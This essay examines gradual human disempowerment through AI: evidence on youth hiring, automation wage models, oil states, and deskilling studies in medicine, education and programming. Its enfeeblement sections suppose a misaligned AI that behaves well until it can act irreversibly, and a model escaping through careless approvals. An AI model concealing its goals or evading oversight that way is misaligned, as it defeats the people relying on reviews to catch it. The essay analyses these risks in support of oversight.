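Some companies blame AI when they lay people off. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while employers nationwide normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The true number could be higher or lower, because a company short of money may prefer to tell investors that it is automating, while another may keep quiet about automation to avoid a scandal. The count also leaves out people companies would have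 hired without AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Most of the evidence for an effect of AI concerns those missing hires. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

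They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

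The gap comes from firms hiring fewer beginners. Young people in exposed jobs left them less often than before, and the drop was at least as large as among young people in the least exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from books and written procedures more easily than knowledge from experience, and that new graduates have mostly the first kind to offer.

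Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect on total employment would be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample, and a little over half of those jobs are in the exposed groups. A gap of 21 percentage points in those groups comes to about 1 percent of all jobs in the sample, and some of the people affected will have found other work.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

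Economists have difficulty separating ChatGPT's effect on jobs from other changes around the time of its release. The US Federal Reserve had started to raise interest rates eight months earlier and kept raising them until July 2023. Expensive borrowing hurts companies that spend heavily now in the hope of growing later, and many of these are software firms, whose staff are also among the most exposed to AI. Technology companies had also hired unusually fast during the pandemic and might have cut back anyway. Either factor would be expected to reduce openings for young programmers after 2022, even without AI.

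Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates or a return to normal after the pandemic could explain why young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI. Growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. The gap was still 18 points after they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. It also remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs were already back at roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers, so the later fall was more than a return to normal.

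Education is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap fell from 18 points to 9. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may hurt graduates in particular because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure. The payroll data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

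The best sign that AI is involved is that young people's employment fell in occupations where users commonly hand tasks over to AI, but not in those where they mostly use it as a helper. To compare occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated requests to Anthropic's model Claude that hand over a task from those in which the user works alongside the model. Neither interest rates nor over-hiring would obviously produce this pattern. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

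Another way to control for general hiring freezes is to compare jobs within the same company, since a freeze should affect them all. An analysis on ProMarket, a site run by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, did this and found that by the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen 5.5 percent relative to less exposed jobs at the same employer, again almost entirely because of reduced hiring. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between whole industries, and it suggests the effect is considerably smaller than the headline figure of 19 percent, although that figure covers another year.

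### Other countries

If AI were the main cause, similar patterns should appear wherever companies use it, and in France they partly do. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) combined official records of hires and departures with a survey of firms' use of AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 were 28 percent lower in March 2026 than in November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and 7.5 percent lower in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations.

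But departures of young people from exposed jobs also fell, by 23 percent compared with 6 percent elsewhere. When fewer people leave, a firm can hire less and keep the same number of staff. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. French graduates looking for a first job are therefore worse off, even if hardly anyone has lost a job to AI.

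Genre and Parpais report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, in which the firms expected AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years. Such forecasts are weak evidence, but the firms do not expect to do without most of their workers, even though they have reason to welcome the savings.

Statistics Canada compared monthly hiring in Canada in the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months before August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced it. According to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), the hiring rate for workers under 30 fell from 3.2 to 3.0 percent in the jobs that AI could most easily take over. It fell more in jobs with little exposure, from 4.0 to 3.3 percent, which is the reverse of the American pattern. The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell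 from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had already dropped from above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, said that people often mistake firms' recovery from over-hiring for an effect of AI. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, also list rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States as possible causes.

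Norway should be a good place to look for an effect of AI on jobs, because 35 percent of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers there tried three methods and found no evidence that AI had made young workers especially vulnerable. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes most of the fall in job advertisements to a weaker economy, but finds that young people are losing out to older ones in fields related to AI.

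AI has probably made it somewhat harder for young people to get started in some occupations, at least in the United States and France. The Norwegian and Canadian results make it unlikely that using AI automatically has a large effect. They provide little evidence about what will happen once AI can do the work of experienced staff, since employers have had capable AI agents for only a short time.

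### What full automation would do to wages

For that question, economists have to rely on models. Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* reaches its prediction that labour's share of income falls towards zero roughly as follows:

1. An employer can rent computing power to do a person's work, so the cost of that computing power is an upper limit on the wage.
2. At first computing power is scarce and expensive. People still do much of the bottleneck work, which growth depends on, and their pay rises as the economy grows.
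3. Rising pay makes it worthwhile to automate that work too. As computing power expands, computers eventually take over all of it.
4. After that, more computing power brings proportionally more output. An extra unit of it is worth the same however much there already is, so its price stops rising, and so do wages.

Let Q be the computing power in use, H the computing power it would take to replace every human worker, and A the output from each unit. In a simplified version of the model's final stage:

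output = A × (Q + H)

total wages = A × H

labour's share of income = H / (Q + H)

Labour's share is one half when computers do as much work as people (Q = H) and 1 percent when they do 99 times as much. Output is 50 times as large in the second case, but total wages are the same. If computing power doubled every year, labour's share would fall from one half to 1 percent in less than seven years.

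The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of a general strike. If everyone stopped working, output would drop from A × (Q + H) to A × Q, a loss equal to labour's share of income. If that share were 1 percent, the strike would be about as disruptive as a mild recession. In the United States today, a general strike would stop nearly everything, even though labour's share is only about 60 percent, because machines still need people to run and repair them. Automation could therefore take away much of workers' power while their share of income was still fairly high.

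This result depends on the assumptions that computers can do every kind of bottleneck work with a finite amount of computing power and that computing power keeps growing. If it stopped growing when Q equalled H, people would keep half of all income permanently.

Restrepo's more optimistic finding, that average wages end up higher than before AGI, depends on a third assumption, that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. In that case, workers in a competitive market cannot earn less in total than they did before AGI, because they could always go off by themselves and produce what they produced then. But a farm worker today also uses land and a tractor, and his pay depends on having them. If machines could make better use of both, the owners of the land and tractor would have no reason to let him use them at the old price.

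Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh include capital in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) and get a more pessimistic result. In their model, wages depend on whether automation, which takes tasks away from people, outpaces investment, which makes the remaining human work more productive. Wages can rise for a long time if automation is slow, but they collapse once machines can do everything. The two papers differ on whether workers end up richer or poorer in absolute terms, but labour's share of income dwindles in both. That decline is the best-supported part of the argument about bargaining power, provided full automation arrives at all.

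### Governments that live on oil

Gradual disempowerment also requires that governments stop serving people they no longer need. No government has yet been able to do without people, but some have depended less on their work. A state with a lot of oil, for example, can pay its soldiers and officials without taxing wages.

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, after he adjusted for income and several other differences. He suggested that oil revenue lets governments keep taxes low, so people demand less of them, and that it also pays for patronage and repression.

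Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil may differ from others for reasons unrelated to oil. The Gulf monarchies, for example, were not democracies before they produced oil. So Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. Countries generally did not, and in some of their tests higher resource income was associated with slightly more democracy.

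Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long history obscures a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Oil began to protect autocrats only after governments nationalised the industry. This fits well with the theory that oil helps rulers by giving them money. But a theory that applies only after a certain date is supported by fewer cases, and many other things changed in the 1970s. Oil probably does help existing autocrats stay in power, but there is much less reason to think that it destroys established democracies. Norway, for example, was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

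Undemocratic governments do not always neglect their citizens, either. Qatar and Kuwait provide their citizens with free health care and well-paid government jobs, though their economies need very little of the citizens' work. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar, where they make up close to nine-tenths of the population, but they have far fewer rights and much lower pay than citizens. If rulers simply looked after the people whose labour they needed, they would treat the foreigners better than the citizens. Equatorial Guinea fits the theory better. Oil made it one of the richest countries in Africa per head, but much of its population stayed poor.

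The outcome seems to depend on whether rulers need people's loyalty, and the analogy with AI is weakest on this point. An oil-rich ruler still depends on human soldiers and police, who have families and might change sides. A ruler with automated security forces would not, so evidence from oil states may understate the danger. But it may also overstate it, because most of these states were poor and autocratic when the oil money arrived, while the countries that lead in AI include several old democracies. No oil state has let most of its people die because it could manage without their labour, so even the worst cases are better evidence that lost leverage leads to poverty and repression than that it leads to extinction.

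### Mass armies, votes and taxes

The two world wars test the opposite case, in which governments suddenly needed almost everyone. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage examined two centuries of taxation in twenty countries and found that governments taxed the rich heavily mainly when they raised mass armies. The top rate of US income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918, while rates rose much less in countries that stayed out of the First World War. Extending the vote did little by itself to raise taxes on the rich.

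Scheve and Stasavage explain this by ideas of fairness. If the state forced poor men to risk their lives, it seemed fair to "conscript" wealth too. This differs somewhat from bargaining power, in which rulers make concessions because soldiers could refuse to fight. The difference matters for AI because a sense of fairness might also protect displaced people, if voters thought that everyone deserved a share of what machines produced. But the wartime argument relied on a sacrifice that people who are no longer needed would not be making.

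The link between military service and voting rights is weaker. Britain gave the vote to all adult men and most women over 30 in 1918, after relying on millions of them to fight and make weapons. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without any such war. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, yet southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until 1965. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history and held no free elections. Being needed helps a group that can already organise and press its claims, but it evidently does not guarantee political rights.

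The period after governments stopped needing mass armies is more useful for judging the effects of AI. The United States ended conscription in 1973, when its top rate of income tax was 70 percent. The rate fell to 28 percent by 1988 and is now 37 percent. Yet no Western democracy took the vote away from the people it no longer conscripted, and most rich countries now spend a larger share of their income on pensions, health care and benefits than they did in 1973. Governments can reverse a tax increase with a single law, but taking away the vote is harder because the people about to lose it can still use it to prevent that.

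This gives some hope that rights can outlast the conditions that produced them. The test is incomplete, however, because the former conscripts still worked and paid taxes. No democracy has had a government that needed neither its citizens' military service nor their work.

### Measuring displacement in the strong sense

The unemployment rate is a poor guide to whether people are losing economic power. It can fall because workers stop looking for work, as it did in November. In Restrepo's model, everyone might also have a job that the economy could easily do without.

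Labour's share of national income is a better measure, but small changes in it are hard to interpret. The American share fell by several percentage points in the early 2000s, long before generative AI, and economists still argue about whether trade, technology or the power of large companies was responsible. A fall from 60 percent to 30 within a decade would be much harder to explain without automation. Excluding the highest earners would also help, because a few thousand AI researchers with enormous salaries could keep labour's share high while most people's pay became a smaller part of national income.

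Statisticians could also track who buys what companies produce. Wages now pay for most consumer spending. If highly automated firms sold a growing share of their output to each other and bought less from firms that employ people, that would be an early sign of the self-sufficient production web that Critch fears. National accounts already record sales between industries, but they do not separate automated firms from others.

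The equivalent for governments is the share of tax revenue that depends on people working. Individual income tax and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. Some of the income tax falls on investments, so the share that depends on work is smaller, but still well over half. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have much the same finances as an oil state. The number of people it still needed for its police and armed forces would show whether it had also lost its other reason to keep the public loyal.

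Strikes offer the most direct measure of workers' leverage. If dockworkers walked out for a week and the cranes kept unloading ships, the dockworkers would have lost their leverage, whatever their wages were. Researchers could compare the output lost per striking worker in the same industry from decade to decade. This might reveal a loss of power years before it appeared in pay or taxes, while people in other industries could still strike effectively.

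## What human enfeeblement means and when it would be dangerous

Enfeeblement, Critch and Krueger's third condition, depends on whether people can still do a task, while economic displacement depends on whether anyone needs them to do it. Dockworkers who lost their leverage to automatic cranes might be as skilled as ever. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the late 1990s, so nobody needs a grandmaster to find the best move, but grandmasters who train with computers play better than their predecessors did. People can also be enfeebled without being displaced. An official who spends her days approving an AI system's decisions may keep her job and salary for years after losing the ability to make those decisions herself.

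Critch and Krueger count both physical and mental weakness as enfeeblement, but they worry mainly that people and institutions with poorer judgement will mismanage dangerous technology, whether AI or something else.

### Forms of enfeeblement

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. After some years, a translator who only corrects machine translations may no longer be able to translate well herself.

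A beginner who uses the software from the start may never acquire the skill. This is harder to notice than the loss of a skill, because nobody's work gets worse. It is also harder to reverse, because a translator who is out of practice can usually recover the skill faster than a beginner can learn it. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, because things would stop working if they didn't. He thinks the habit of learning could decay very quickly if machines kept everything running.

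People can also lose confidence in their own judgement while their skill stays intact. A translator who spots a mistake in a machine translation but trusts the machine over their own judgement will let it through, with the same result as if they had missed it.

An institution can lose competence even when its members are capable. In 2000 the US government decided to refurbish an old type of nuclear warhead, but its engineers no longer knew how to make one of the materials, known as Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records from the 1980s and that almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Although the engineers were capable, they could not make the material again until 2008. AI played no part in this, but an agency that left such a process to software could lose the knowledge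 in much the same way.

Delegating to AI becomes enfeeblement when it weakens the abilities people need to delegate successfully. According to Critch and Krueger, people must be able to understand what a system will do, tell it what they want, and regain control if that fails, for example by shutting it down. Delegation does not by itself weaken these abilities. A company director who hires an accountant can still ask sensible questions about the accounts. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) similarly argues that the danger lies less in losing a skill than in delegating without clear limits, so that AI systems take over the evaluation as well as the work.

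### From delegation to a deployment error

Suppose an AI company lets its AI systems test new models for dangerous abilities, because the systems are faster than the staff and usually better at it. The staff stop designing tests themselves. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI in this way gradually makes people worse at it, because they have fewer occasions to look for evidence and question what they are told.

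They then start to miss errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which even experienced programmers treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automatic tests. Staff who missed an error in a report on a new model's abilities might deploy the model without realising how powerful it was. If they missed an error about its goals, they might trust a misaligned system. Critch and Krueger classify these failures as unrecognised power and unrecognised misalignment.

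People who have to approve one request after another eventually stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. A tired reviewer might give internet access to a model that is still being studied, and so release it unintentionally. Careless approvals could also affect later models, because developers often train them on human feedback.

Eventually, nobody can judge the AI systems or do without them. By then, systems from many companies may depend on each other in ways no regulator can follow, and if they caused a catastrophe together, no single developer would be responsible.

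Whether a system is prepotent depends on people's abilities as well as its own. Enfeeblement could therefore make a system already in use unsurvivable by leaving people less able to control it, as a war could, though more slowly. Critch and Krueger would count this as a kind of involuntary release. If an AI system ran a power grid, engineers today might be able to replace it within a month, but they might not be able to after thirty years of relying on it.

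Enfeeblement might make voluntary release more likely, though Critch and Krueger do not say so. One of their examples of voluntary release is a developer who deploys a dangerous system after hearing morally confusing arguments, possibly from an AI system. People who no longer trusted their own judgement would presumably be easier to persuade.

This path has a weak point, because people stay in practice if they often have to correct a system's mistakes, and their loss of skill matters less if it hardly ever makes any. But reliability is only a partial answer, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983, because the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

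A decline in human reviewers' skill can cancel out an improvement in an AI system's accuracy. Suppose a system makes one serious error in every 1,000 decisions and its reviewers catch 95 percent of those errors. Over 100,000 decisions, it makes 100 errors and five get through. A better system makes only one error in 10,000, but its reviewers are out of practice and catch half, so five of its ten errors still get through. If the reviewers had caught 70 percent, only three would have got through.

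Software may well get better at avoiding ordinary errors faster than reviewers get worse at catching them. The greater danger is a misaligned system that behaves well until it can do something irreversible, because its good record would give reviewers no reason to stay alert.

### Three tests of dependence

One can judge whether people depend dangerously on a system by asking whether they could detect a serious mistake, do the job without the system, and rebuild the skill in time. People who can't detect mistakes may unknowingly keep using a bad system. People who can detect mistakes but can't do the job themselves may have to keep running a system they know is dangerous.

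An adult with a calculator passes all three tests. She will notice if lunch for two comes to $4,000, she can add up the bill on paper, and she could relearn long division in an afternoon. A child who never learned arithmetic might not notice the wrong total. *The extended hollowed mind* argues that the comparison with calculators suits AI that follows set procedures or looks things up, but is misleading for AI that does the reasoning itself. People need that kind of reasoning to recognise a bad answer.

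A pilot who rarely flies by hand is a harder case. American Airlines captain Warren Vanderburgh was already worried about this nearly thirty years ago, according to *Who's Flying the Plane?* (Schooling, 2026). In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew stalled the aircraft and failed to recognise the stall despite repeated warnings, and all 228 people on board died. Confusing instruments contributed to the crash. More practice at flying by hand at high altitude might have prevented it, but the crew had less than five minutes once the autopilot was off.

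Even so, flying has become much safer as automation has spread, and airlines can require pilots to practise in simulators. Part of the improvement came from investigating crashes and fixing their causes, which would be impossible after human extinction.

Suppose a ministry's AI system has written a national plan for food supplies, and the officials can check its sums but not whether its assumptions are sensible. They could ask a second AI system, but if the two disagreed, they wouldn't know which to believe. They could continue last year's policy for a while, but training new experts would take years. The danger depends largely on who else can assess the plan. If universities or farmers' groups can, someone will probably point out a bad mistake, but if they all rely on the same AI system, they won't be able to judge its assumptions either.

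E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops* describes a society that fails all three tests. People live underground in separate rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies everything they need. Each worker knows his own duties, but "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". When the music develops a fault and the bathwater begins to smell, people complain and then get used to it. Eventually the repair committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. As the air turns foul, people talk of teaching the inhabitants of Sumatra to run the central power station in France. When the Machine stops, the people who depend on it die.

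Forster's characters notice the faults but have lost the habit of doing anything about them. A reviewer who notices a problem but approves the work anyway is also of little use. Humanity survives in the story because some people live on the surface without the Machine. Enfeeblement could end in extinction only if everyone depended on the failing system, or if the system made the Earth unlivable for those who didn't.

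### Tools as part of the mind

Some philosophers would deny that dependence on a tool makes a person weaker. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address there, as another person would recall it from memory. They conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. They argue that a process outside the head is thinking if we would call it thinking inside the head. By this reasoning, we should judge the abilities of a person and an AI system together, and taking the system away would be like removing part of the person's brain. Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems".

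In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa reply that being connected to a mind does not make an object part of it. But even someone who accepts Clark and Chalmers's view can worry about enfeeblement, because Clark and Chalmers require the tool to be reliably available and agree that a person becomes less capable without it. Otto, the man in their example, wrote his notebook himself, whereas a company can change an AI assistant overnight. In another of their examples, Otto's double has written down the wrong street, so he confidently walks to the wrong place.

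The idea of the extended mind is least reassuring when a person's job is to check the AI system, because if the system counts as part of that person's mind, no one independent is left to check it.

### Would a few specialists be enough?

Most people can't make antibiotics or repair a power station, but they get by because a few people can. Perhaps a few thousand experts could likewise keep the skills that matter for AI while everyone else forgot them.

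This could work, but the experts will retire and have to be replaced. A profession whose members are spread evenly across 40-year careers loses a quarter of them in ten years and half in twenty if it recruits nobody. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that AI could take over the simple jobs that beginners in computer security learn from, such as basic scans and log analysis. The Decoder's *Returns on intuition* reports that Anthropic is hiring more people with long experience and skipping entry-level staff. One company can do this because others have trained the people it hires, but if every company did it, they would eventually have nobody experienced to hire.

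Governments could pay for training that companies won't provide, as they pay soldiers to train for wars they hope to avoid. The experts would also need to regularly work without AI, since they may use it more than anyone else and lose their skills first.

### Past warnings and AI teachers

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful, because they would stop exercising their memories. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* mentions later worries about calculators, search engines and social media. The king was probably right that people would memorise less, but writing preserved far more knowledge than was lost that way. This history is evidence that people adapt to new tools, and a reason to be suspicious of predictions of general mental decline.

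The example of books is weaker evidence about AI that makes judgements, because readers still have to decide whether a book is right. Societies have also lost important knowledge without noticing. The British navy largely eliminated scurvy with lemon juice after 1795, but switched in the 1860s to limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had made voyages so short that hardly anyone noticed the difference until scurvy struck a naval expedition to the Arctic in 1875. A reliable AI system might similarly keep its users from noticing that they have lost skills.

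AI can also teach. *Empowerment or dependency?*, a review of research on music education, describes how software can help learners with tasks they can't yet manage and withdraw the help as they improve. This should work well for people who want to learn. Designers can discourage copying by those who just want an answer. But in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who received feedback discouraging copying later did only about as well without help as those who had never used AI.

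Russell suggests that well-designed machines would sometimes refuse to help, as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. But companies may find such machines hard to sell if a competitor's assistant always helps.

### The people who oversee AI

Enfeeblement could be dangerous even if most people remained as capable as ever, because very few people judge whether advanced AI systems are safe to deploy. Those few also have some of the best AI assistants and use them heavily.

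Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about the company's model Claude and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so most were still checking what Claude did. But some feared that by relying on it too much they might lose the coding skills they needed to supervise it, a difficulty Anthropic calls a "paradox of supervision". One engineer compared using Claude to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and now even for the daily commute. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a problem that only an experienced person could recognise. The survey and interviews recorded staff's impressions in August 2025 and did not measure lost skill, but mistakes by these staff could matter a great deal.

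Critch and Krueger propose watching for enfeeblement by tracking abilities such as attention span, literacy, numeracy and working memory. Population-wide averages would miss a decline among a few thousand AI specialists. A company could test its own reviewers more directly by hiding known faults in the work they check and counting how many they catch, much as airports add images of fake weapons to baggage scans. It could also occasionally switch off its AI assistants for a day to see what the staff could still do without them.

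## Evidence on whether relying on AI weakens skills and judgement

In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors then used it for some patients and not for others. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

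The doctors' detection rate fell by a fifth within months, which is alarming, but reliance on the software may not explain all of the drop. The margin of error puts the drop between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the doctors had also become much busier. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting the assisted ones, and tired doctors miss more. According to The Hospitalist, detection fell most in the centres that had started with the highest rates. Better doctors may have had more skill to lose, or those centres' high rates in the first quarter may have been luck.

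A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using the software, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The margin of error for the experienced doctors just excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study. The result for inexperienced doctors is less certain, because three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

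Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, while the Norwegians had given it up, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors had become less watchful but had not forgotten how to recognise a growth. People who are less watchful could still miss a dangerous mistake, but they could take over again if they had to.

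### Learning with an assistant

Randomised experiments on learning give clearer evidence of cause. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48 percent and the tutor raised them by 127 percent. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor largely avoided this harm, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised without AI, so practice grades overstated what both groups had learned.

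Much shorter use can also reduce how well people perform without AI. In the second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 people solved fraction problems online, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. After 11 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and set three more. People who had used it solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for the others. (In the first experiment the gap was 17 points, but its rules excluded more weak participants from the group without AI.) Most of the loss was among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent.

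Ten minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so the participants had probably missed some practice or lost patience with doing the work themselves, especially since their pay did not depend on getting it right. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about skills that people already have and use every day.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers, a group closer to the people who matter for AI safety. More than half had at least seven years' experience. They completed two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before, and half could ask an AI assistant for help. The assisted group did not finish significantly faster, and they scored about four points lower out of 27 on a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing faults, which reviewers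 of AI-written code have to do. Shen and Tamkin think the unassisted group learned more because they made more mistakes, typically three compared with one, and had to work out what had gone wrong.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who left all the coding to it averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The Turkish experiment is better evidence that the type of help matters, because the researchers chose who got hints.

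AI can also improve what people later do alone. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 2024 experiment with 274 people. Those who got mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for those who got no help. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota in which law students used AI at the start of a project and then had to continue without it. The researchers had feared that these students would struggle to apply rules they had not pieced together themselves, but they did better than the comparison group. According to Midwest Frontier AI, the trial had only about 100 participants, and the comparison group could use AI as a final editor. Perhaps a clear summary gave the first group a better start. Students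 near the end of a law degree also know how to question an answer, while a 15-year-old learning maths may not.

### Months and years of use

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, gave an AI drafting tool to some of 133 patent lawyers, chosen at random, and followed all 133 for three months. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that after 90 days the tool improved drafts by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to lift an average lawyer above about 65 percent of colleagues.

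All the lawyers then reviewed a patent without AI. Senior lawyers who had worked with the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than other seniors, so they had apparently learned from it. Juniors who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly than in the comparison group. Autor and colleagues suspect that the tool sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Autor told Fortune that young professionals should beware of "the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

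The finding about juniors rests on only 24 people who took the unaided test, seven of them in the comparison group, according to a Korean summary of the experiment (2026). Google paid for the study and supplied the tool. The gains among seniors are some evidence against a general deskilling effect, at least over three months.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period but has weaker evidence of causation. Yao studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The records do not show who used AI, so Yao looked for likely traces of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt, though people who do that may just be choosing easy problems. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users with stronger traces improved slightly more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in the traces was associated with gaining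 about 18 fewer rating points, or 6 percent of the average gain. But among recent entrants who had reached the finals of a contest that bans AI, those whose traces had grown most tended to be on higher-scoring teams.

Yao also cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, which found that when call-centre workers' AI assistant broke down, they still handled chats faster than they had before using it. They had evidently learned something from its suggestions. Taken together, the longer studies suggest that people who already know the work can learn from AI, while beginners may rely on it instead of learning the work themselves. The studies give no sign that everyone who works with AI gets worse.

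### Accepting a wrong answer

A reviewer also has to use her skill when a machine has already given an answer. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating supposedly suggested by AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so 80 and 20 percent of the time. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions that they could probably have corrected.

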